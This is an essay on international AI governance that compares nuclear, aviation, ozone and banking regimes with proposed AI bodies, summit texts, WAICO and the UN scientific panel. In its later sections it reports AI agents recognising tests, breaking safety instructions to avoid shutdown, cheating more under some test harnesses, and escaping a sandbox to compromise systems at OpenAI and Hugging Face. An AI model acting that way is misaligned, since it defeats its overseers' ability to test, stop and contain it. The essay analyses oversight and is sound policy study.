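In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites and reached conclusions about 175 states, according to a 2025 speech by the agency. That reach is impressive, but the conclusions differ in strength. The agency had reached its "broader conclusion", which also covers undeclared material, for only 75 states, according to a June 2026 EU statement. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers had wanted a system that bound other countries more tightly than themselves, and they got one. They open selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

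The agency's most serious current failure is in Iran. In June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That is more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed several nuclear sites, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. By November 2026 inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency no longer knew where the uranium was, and its monthly check of it was well over a year late.

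The International Atomic Energy Agency had measured Iran's uranium reliably, but it could not keep its access or make Iran restore it. In November 2025 its board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand a report from Iran. The Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda reported that Russia and China voted against. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China each have a veto. An alignment body that lost access to a laboratory would be worse off, because it would have no reliable earlier measurement.

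### Audit scores in aviation

At the Chicago conference that founded ICAO in 1944, the United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted governments to share out the routes. Delegates left most of this dispute to deals between pairs of countries and gave the new organisation the technical work. This is an encouraging precedent for separating technical alignment from arguments about values.

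ICAO audits governments rather than aircraft. It asks each state hundreds of questions about matters such as its aviation laws, inspector training and accident investigations. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's safety plan set a target of 75 per cent for every state by 2022, but the world average was still below 70 per cent.

The audits can force improvements even though ICAO cannot ground an airline. In 2015 it published a "significant safety concern" about how Thailand certified its airlines. Other governments acted on the finding. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

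A country can also score well in an audit and still approve a dangerous product. The United States had scored about 90 per cent, far above the average, when its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. The aircraft's software could push its nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. Other regulators had largely relied on the American approval. An audit of national AI institutes could fail in the same way, by giving a high score to an institute that had approved a misaligned model.

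### A gas that anyone can measure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It weights each chemical by the harm it does. CFC-11 has a weight of 1, and halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10, so a country that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5 tonnes of halon-1301 has a weighted total of 150.

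The Montreal Protocol originally required only a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs, but it also required members to review the limits against the latest science at least every four years. Three panels inform these reviews by assessing the atmosphere, the effects on health and the environment, and the technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could judge whether a substitute cleaned circuit boards or cooled food well enough. In 1990 members agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Members can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

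Countries have since phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances. In their 2022 assessment, scientists expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066. Powerful members still obtained exceptions. Rich countries were due to give up the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but the United States won exemptions covering more than a third of its earlier use.

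In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter after 2012, although countries had declared almost no production for years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The Montreal Protocol's reporting system had missed the violation for about six years, but foreign scientists could measure the gas in the air without anyone's permission. A misaligned model leaves no comparable trace outside the company that runs it until it causes an incident.

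### Banks that measured their own risk

Central bank governors from ten rich countries founded the Basel Committee after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974. The committee has no legal power, so its standards take effect only when governments adopt them. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital rule between themselves. This put pressure on Japan, whose banks could lend more cheaply because they held less capital. A year later the whole committee agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk.

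A bank that has lent 100 million dollars on houses, weighted at 50 per cent, and 100 million to companies, weighted at 100 per cent, has 150 million in weighted assets and needs 8 per cent of that, or 12 million, in capital. The rule worked at first. The average ratio of capital to weighted assets at major banks in the committee's member countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, although a recession and pressure from investors probably contributed.

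In 2004 the committee let large banks estimate the weights with their own models. If the bank in the example calculated a weight of 15 per cent for its mortgages, its capital requirement would fall to 9.2 million dollars even though its loans would be no safer. In the summer of 2007 the British lender Northern Rock announced a higher dividend after its regulator had approved its models. That September its customers queued to withdraw their savings after it had run short of the market funding it depended on, a risk that the capital ratio did not measure.

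The committee later asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Some estimates differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent could have reported anything from 8 to 12 per cent. In 2017 the committee agreed on a floor that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. This is probably Basel's most useful lesson for alignment, because AI companies also design most of the tests of their own models. Under a similar rule, a developer could use its own tests to argue for stricter precautions than an outside test required, but not for weaker ones.

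### How alignment compares

All four bodies worked with numerical measures, some more dependable than others. Rival governments can weigh the same uranium, and scientists in different countries can sample the same air. Bank ratios and audit scores depend more on judgement, and the worst failures occurred where that judgement was wrong. Alignment scores are less dependable still, because they depend heavily on the test harness. Computing power is easier to count, but it measures a model's scale, not its goals.

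Leading states also had a common interest, though not always from the start. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an analysis by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China may both want to avoid losing control of AI, but each would distrust a rule that froze the other's lead. Alignment therefore partly meets the condition of a common interest.

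Each body could draw on industry experts, but those experts brought conflicts of interest. The ozone panels had an advantage because many of their engineers came from companies that bought CFCs rather than made them. But most people who understand frontier models from the inside work for the developers. Banks, hospitals and software firms that use AI agents daily could supply some independent knowledge, though they rarely see training records or model weights.

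Countries that stayed out also faced penalties. Ozone treaty members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and an airline from a poorly supervised country could lose its routes. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could make access to AI technology or computing resources depend on participation, or restrict imports of AI from countries without certification. These penalties would work well against a country that buys its chips and models abroad, but much less well against the United States, where most of the leading models come from.

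### Blueprints for AI institutions

Ho and colleagues propose four types of institution, and say that new or existing organisations could take on the work.

| Proposed institution | Its task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN climate panel, the ozone science panel | Little research to assess; political pressure |
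| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share access | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities; weak infrastructure in poor countries |
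| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | The research centre CERN, the fusion project ITER | Access to models; drawing researchers away from companies |

The AI Safety Project would address alignment most directly. Ho and colleagues would give it computing power, engineers and models obtained through agreements with leading developers. Companies might refuse to share their models, because outsiders could copy them or learn how to reproduce them. Ho and colleagues reply that researchers can develop many tests with only the access a customer has, and can study the inner workings of older, less sensitive models. Researchers could also work for the project and a company at the same time, which would keep them close to frontier development but bring back the conflict of interest.

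The Governance Organization would need the project's results before it could monitor alignment. The IAEA could measure a physical quantity from the start, but an AI inspectorate founded now would have to monitor paperwork or computing power while researchers looked for a better measure. Ho and colleagues also warn that a group of like-minded states may find it harder to bring in others later.

Belfield, whose paper dates from September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025, goes into more detail about inspection and penalties. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, also promote the technology and share its benefits. It would grow in five steps:

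1. National AI institutes test the next generation of models.
2. They build up their network and share information.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency checks compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, later through remote monitoring.
5. It tries out inspections of the largest data centres.

Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would penalize noncompliance by exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Chips become outdated quickly, so a state could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. The supply chain is also narrow. Belfield writes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item on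 the nuclear suppliers' export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would begin with a chip register and later add audits and hardware checks of the kinds that verification researchers have studied.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and might look like a new division between privileged and excluded states. It would also probably leave China out at first, although Belfield argues that it would give China a way to regain access to chips, which existing export controls do not. Leaving China out is a serious weakness for alignment, because the agency could not inspect Chinese developers. The plan also relies on better models continuing to need much more computing power.

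Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also compared the institution that he and Finland's president were proposing to the IAEA in September 2026, according to A News. The comparison fits best for setting standards and helping with verification, and less well for the institution's other task, convening states when AI systems pass agreed levels of ability. The IAEA has a fixed threshold for concern, measured in kilograms of nuclear material, whereas the new body would have to rely on test results that a model or its developer might influence.

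### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those also stress its limits.

A common objection to the nuclear comparison is that uranium is physical and software is not. Belfield answers that training is physical even if the finished model isn't, and estimates that by 2030 a single frontier training run could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power. Hatz also cites Mauricio Baker, who argued in 2023 that verification could become manageable if it focused on hardware and governments prepared early. This is a strong reply where training is concerned, but a weak one after a model has been trained, because releasing its weights has no direct nuclear parallel, as Sastry and colleagues point out in work that Hatz reviews. They also note that chips do not give off radiation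 that would help inspectors find them.

Critics also say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but still disagree about AI. Belfield expects independent tests to settle more of that disagreement than speculation can. That may happen for hacking or biological weapons, where the question is whether a model can help with a task. It is less likely for alignment while models so often recognise that they are being tested.

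Others doubt that the IAEA is worth copying. Belfield replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Events in Iran since then partly support both views, because the agency knew almost exactly what nuclear material Iran had but could do little once it could no longer track that material.

AI also changes faster than international organisations do, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Belfield argues persuasively that national regulators can supervise these companies while an international agency checks the results, because only five to ten companies can afford frontier training. Belfield's response to the speed of AI is that the agency could start small and grow, as the IAEA did. But the IAEA needed thirteen years to produce its model inspection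 agreement, which would be far too long for AI.

Hatz defends the analogy differently, arguing that it can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and arms races, and gives reasons to avoid plans that lock in one country's advantage. It also shows that serious people once considered giving an international authority control of a dangerous technology, which makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but gives little support for reproducing it.

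### What four cases can show

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. IAEA inspectors have entered many sensitive sites, for example, so it is false that rivals never allow foreign inspectors into them. Showing that a particular condition causes success takes many more cases, including some that failed.

Suppose 10 technical bodies succeeded and 20 failed, and that eight of the successes and 16 of the failures had a measurable quantity. The proportion is 80 per cent in both groups, so measurement doesn't explain why some succeeded and others failed. A researcher who studied only the 10 successes might wrongly credit measurement for their success.

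From the 1940s the International Whaling Commission limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales. It had scientific advisers, and its members included the main whaling nations. But the limit was too high and covered all species together, so whalers could keep killing the most valuable species as it disappeared. Members could also opt out of a limit by objecting to it. Antarctic blue whales fell to less than 1 per cent of their original population.

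The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. Belfield recounts that when states tried to add inspections in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets, so this failure may be at least as relevant to alignment as the success of the ozone treaty.

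Even a full list of cases would not show what would have happened without these bodies. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord on the absence of direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe on the danger of generalising from one case with a biased record. Scientists can at least model what the atmosphere would have been like without the ozone treaty, but nobody can model how many more countries would have built nuclear weapons without the IAEA. A fairer comparison would start with every body that states founded or seriously proposed to control a dangerous technology, including those never created, such as the nuclear authority proposed in the Baruch Plan.

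## What international AI agreements say about values and safety

The main international texts on AI contain no figure comparable to the 8 kilograms of missing plutonium that IAEA inspectors look for, or the tonnes of CFCs that members of the Montreal Protocol count. States have instead agreed on words such as "safe", "trustworthy" and "human-centric", which each government can interpret for itself. These words still matter because they show which problems states were willing to name, and the negotiators of a later treaty would probably start from them.

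### What the texts promise

| Text | On control and safety | On values | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles, 2019, revised 2024 | People can have misbehaving systems "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" | "Human rights, democratic and human-centred values" | OECD members and some other states, not China |
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Life and death decisions "should not be ceded to AI systems" | Human rights and human dignity | All 193 members; the US did not belong at the time |
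| Bletchley summit, 2023 | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "Human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI; human rights | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul summit, 2024 (ministers' statement) | Models' "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Safe, innovative and inclusive AI | 27 states and the EU, not China |
| Paris summit, 2025 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | "Open, inclusive, transparent, ethical" AI | About 60 states, including China, not the US or UK |
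| Delhi summit, 2026 | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Benefits for all humanity; national sovereignty | More than 80 states, including the US and China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Safe and secure AI | Ethical, people-centred AI; fair access | 38 signatories by November 2026, including China, not the US |

Under the OECD Principles, people should be able, "as appropriate," to override a system that behaves in undesired ways. A tester could check whether they can, but the Principles set no procedure. UNESCO's sentence is about which decisions people should keep for themselves. A hospital that let an AI system decide alone which patients to treat would go against it even if the system did exactly what its owners intended.

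The Bletchley Declaration mentions alignment by name. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reports that the United States and China both agreed to it. The declaration opens with a statement of values, in which the participants affirm that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and welcome efforts to protect human rights (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

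*The Bletchley Declaration* does not commit governments to making companies test their models. In it, states "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, which includes testing and evaluations. They "encourage" everyone concerned to be open about their plans in a "context-appropriate" way. If a company released a frontier model without testing whether it stops when told to, it would be ignoring this advice, but no government would have broken a promise.

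Six months later, ministers in Seoul said more specifically that severe risks could come from a model's "propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The word "propensity" brings in alignment, which a list of dangerous abilities would have left out. The ministers also planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris, but the text of that summit contained no thresholds. China took part in the Seoul ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

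### Who stayed out

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, according to Tsinghua University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence International Governance. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The United States seems to have wanted less governance altogether. At the summit, its vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias.

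According to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), both governments endorsed the Delhi declaration a year later. The summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Secure and trusted systems were one of its seven themes, which also included economic growth, science and access to AI resources.

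The Delhi text was also easy to accept. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations signed it, and that it contains no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers and lists respect for national sovereignty among the declaration's themes. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit*, the declaration promotes voluntary guidelines, and the American delegation warned against centralised global control.

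The number of states that accepted a summit text roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while the subject moved from the dangers of frontier models to the spread of AI's benefits. The growth in support is therefore poor evidence of growing agreement on safety. This pattern fits the warning of Downs and colleagues that states can easily comply with an agreement that requires little of them. The Bletchley declaration is a partial exception, since it named a hard technical problem and still had the support of both leading AI powers, but it too contained no government commitment an outsider could check.

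### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has gone beyond declarations by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). A Chinese foreign ministry official said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

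Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists the founders besides China as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

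The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify it, in November 2026, and that it has 38 founding members. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru also dates the agreement itself to 26 November, but does not name a third state that has ratified it.

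Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyzed the agreement article by article. The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to all, to create a fair environment for its development, to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and to address risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. It also limits WAICO's work to civilian uses.

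WAICO's functions would be to match members that need AI with members that supply it, help countries build skills, and coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards. It would also support joint research and open-source software, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. None of these functions involves testing models, inspecting companies or collecting incident reports.

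If WAICO takes up alignment, it would most likely do so by coordinating technical standards. Its council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a committee to write a common test of whether AI agents stop on command. The committee would need access to models, and Magliveras describes no obligation for members to provide it. Chinese companies could supply their models if their government approved, but the leading American developers are outside the organisation's reach.

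The voting rules could also cause problems if few states join at first. The council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must be present. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and 18 could carry a decision if all 26 voted. But if WAICO started with three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Early members could write rules of procedure that later members would find hard to change.

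The agreement allows companies and individuals to help fund WAICO, if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. This is a reasonable way to fund training courses, but if WAICO ever assessed the safety of models, it might be judging its donors' products.

In his speech at the conference, Xi Jinping said that China would keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and offer 5,000 training places to developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also opposed stretching national security too far. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* connects this objection to a fear that rich countries will use safety as a pretext for withholding technology. It cites a US directive that had suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models a month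 earlier as an example. A government with that fear has a reason to prefer an organisation that begins with training and access. Training could still help with alignment indirectly, since a country with skilled staff can at least check the models it buys.

### Scoring what the texts emphasise

Some researchers have tried to compare such texts systematically by coding them, which means scoring each text on set features. In 2025 Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than 100 institutions that deal with AI. They found that the institutions were concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little division of labour among them. They examined how the institutions relate to one another, not which values the institutions promote.

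Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, added values to the comparison. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chose 15 prominent texts and institutions and scored the emphasis that each places on various principles as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

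A negative result means that a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one means that it leans towards sovereignty and development. The EU's AI Act scores −2, the lowest possible value. Only one set of scores produces it, with nothing for the first three principles and full marks for the other two:

(0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

The OECD Principles and the Bletchley declaration each score −1, the Seoul declaration −0.5, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, and UNESCO's Recommendation +1. WAICO, still a proposal in June 2026, scores +2. Among the 15 cases, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration have membership open to all states and lean clearly towards sovereignty and development.

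The index is a poor guide to how much a text emphasises safety. WAICO's score of +2 could come from full marks for safety and none for rights, (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1), or from no emphasis on either, (1 + 1 + 0) − (0 + 0). The action plan that China published with the proposal does list "safety and controllability" among its principles.

The index's weighting also makes texts seem to lean towards development. It adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a text with full marks for all five scores +1. If the index averaged each group instead of summing it, that text would score 0, the EU's law would score −1, and WAICO would score between +0.5 and about +0.67. The EU's law and WAICO would then no longer look equally far from the centre.

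Guey and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They chose and scored the cases without formally checking whether other coders would agree, and their 15 cases are a small part of a field with more than 100 institutions. They also compared a founding statement, which tends to be broad, with negotiated laws, which tend to be specific. Part of the distance between WAICO and the EU may therefore reflect the different stages they have reached. The data are published, so others can change the scores or weights.

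They also made three predictions that can be checked against the events of July. The first was that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and so far they are. The second was that it would set no political condition for membership. This also holds, since the agreement opens it to all states, although the council has to approve each application. The third was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which a group of mostly rich countries founded in 2020 on the basis of shared democratic values. The overlap is small, but it includes at least two WAICO founders, Brazil and Serbia.

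The study scores how developed an institution is by giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO's score is already out of date because it had only one point in June, and the agreement signed in July provides for all five. On this scale it would now rank with or above the OECD Principles before doing any technical work. Counting these provisions gives little indication of whether an organisation can examine a model.

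Guey and colleagues think WAICO will most likely serve more as a place where developing countries agree on positions before taking them to larger forums than as a rival set of rules. If they are right, WAICO's main effect on alignment may be on what the UN discusses, because states that attend mainly for access to AI will ask what they would lose under a safety rule.

### Why nobody can look up human values

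Governments and organisations may agree on a word but disagree about what it means. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations and coded the principles in them by hand. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, but no principle appeared in all of them. Guidelines that shared a principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Most of the guidelines date from before chatbots became popular, but diplomatic texts have the same weakness. Also in 2019, the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed AI principles, drawn from the OECD's, that call for respect for "democratic values".

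National rules show more specifically what governments mean by values. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee turned these rules into a test. A company needs one list of questions its model should refuse to answer and another list it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample from the first list and no more than 5 per cent of a sample from the second.

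The United States has no comparable law for privately sold chatbots, and its constitution limits what the government can require people and companies to say. But an executive order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models should not favour. Many Americans would dispute that description, so even a neutrality rule contains a political judgement.

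Governments can disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse the same request. If a user asks for an essay in favour of ending one-party rule in China, a service in China that writes it would very probably break the rules there. A developer that had trained its model to refuse, however, would struggle to persuade an American agency that the model was neutral. A company can sell one model in both countries with different filters, but a tester then has to know which country's rules apply before marking the answer.

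Human rights treaties do not settle the matter either. The United States and China have both signed the UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, but the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. The first covenant protects freedom of expression but allows laws to restrict it to protect public order, and governments disagree about how far such laws may go. A treaty that required models to follow "human values" would either leave each government to apply its own interpretation or adopt one side's.

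### Agreeing on control without agreeing on values

States may not need to agree on values to cooperate on technical alignment, and the texts give this view some support. China's action plan calls for controllable AI, the OECD Principles ask for a way to override systems, and the United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration's wording on control. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a study of 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, makes a similar argument about AI in general. It recommends cooperation in specific fields, where practical results can build up without agreement on broad principles.

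A shared test could avoid political content, so neither government would have to accept the other's view of free speech. Testers in both countries could give an agent a routine job, such as sorting 10,000 invoices, and order it to stop halfway. They would record whether it stopped, whether it reported truthfully what it had done, and whether it had used any files or accounts outside its instructions. The agent might recognise the test, but both countries would face that problem.

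The texts agree less about human control than they seem to, because they rarely say which people should have it. If a ministry orders a company to make its assistant hand over a user's messages, and the user tells the assistant to keep them private, one of them will lose control whatever the assistant does. The user, the company and the government will seldom disagree, however, about whether someone should be able to order the assistant to stop a task.

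Obedience can also be dangerous. A model that follows every instruction will help an operator who wants to persecute a minority or build a weapon. A complete standard would therefore have to specify when a model should refuse, and states would again have to negotiate over values. They could postpone that argument by first requiring only that models obey orders to stop, since a stopped agent usually does less harm than one that keeps going, though an agent running a hospital's ventilators would be an exception.

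Honesty is the hardest part of safety to separate from values. A chatbot trained to deny knowledge of a banned political event does what its government wants, but it would fail a test of whether its answers match the information it has. Negotiators could limit the shared test to whether an agent accurately reports its own actions, which every operator needs to know. This would work only if training a model to mislead people about politics did not also make it less truthful about its own work. Researchers would have to establish that by experiment.

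## How international scientific panels have assessed alignment

Diplomats need scientists to read the research and tell them whether anyone has run such an experiment and how far to trust the result. Two international efforts now do this for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports to all UN members, and the International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. Neither tests models itself, so its value depends on what evidence its scientists can see and who can change its text.

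### How the UN panel works

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed.

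The appointments were more contentious than the resolution. The United States requested a recorded vote, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

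The panel has two American and two Chinese members, the most the resolution allows per country. American scientists take part even though the US government, which has authority over most of the leading developers, opposed the panel.

The panel may only synthesise existing research, and its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It will not set rules or enforce standards, according to UN News (2026). Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, said policy recommendations would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, Inter Press Service reported. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI. The panel therefore could not assess a case in which an agent in a weapons system ignored an order to stop, even if the same model also ran a company's accounts.

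The resolution does not say how panel members should settle disagreements, so the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out the rules themselves. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles.

The panel's first report states that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members wrote it within about three months of their first meeting, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report does not show whether 39 members supported a particular sentence or only 25, which is a serious omission on alignment because experts disagree about how dangerous the problem is.

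### The preliminary report

The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from farming and health to children's safety, and discusses alignment in several of them. It places four risks under alignment: bias, deception that an AI system initiates, loss of control and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sycophancy develops because people prefer answers that agree with them, and the report links it to documented deaths. Counting sycophancy as an alignment risk means that alignment is already a problem for ordinary chatbot users, as well as a future problem for operators of powerful agents.

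The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents disobeying them are accumulating. In laboratory settings, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel lists three unsolved tasks: making sure that agents behave as intended, that they do not deceive evaluators and that they remain controllable as their abilities grow.

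The report also finds that nobody has yet made human oversight measurable by setting specific expectations about when a person can intervene, whether the agent's actions can be reversed and who is accountable. Putting a human reviewer at every step does not necessarily help. The report suggests assigning people to tasks that involve great uncertainty or ethical judgement, or whose results can't be checked automatically. It also says that evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users, which fits the evidence that changing the harness can double how often an agent cheats.

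The report has no confidence scale. The panel states flatly that reliable methods of control "are lacking" and more cautiously that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not say how sure it is of either statement. Some of the references are also old. To support the claim that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped, the panel cites a theoretical paper from 2015, which predates today's agents. The claim is probably right, but that paper cannot show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

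A list of evidence gaps near the end of the report covers productivity, jobs, biological weapons, the environment, supply chains, the effectiveness of governance and the effects of AI on individuals and societies, but not alignment. The panel describes the list as examples, so the omission doesn't mean that it considers alignment settled. But a government would want to know how often agents break instructions in ordinary use, which training methods reduce this and how well laboratory results predict it. The panel calls the overall problem unsolved without explaining how much is known about each of these questions.

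The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* states that if governments wait for conclusive evidence before they regulate AI, the evidence may arrive too late to be useful. This is a reason to publish early and to label weak evidence clearly, since governments may have to act on it.

### The September brief on misalignment

On 21 September 2026, the panel released an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief. The brief examined an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed the incident about two months earlier.

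The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) mainly argues that loss of control becomes possible when three conditions coincide: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. An agent with a bad goal but little skill will probably fail, and a skilled one may do no harm outside its environment if that environment is properly sealed. Bengio says in the brief that researchers had long warned of this combination and that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system.

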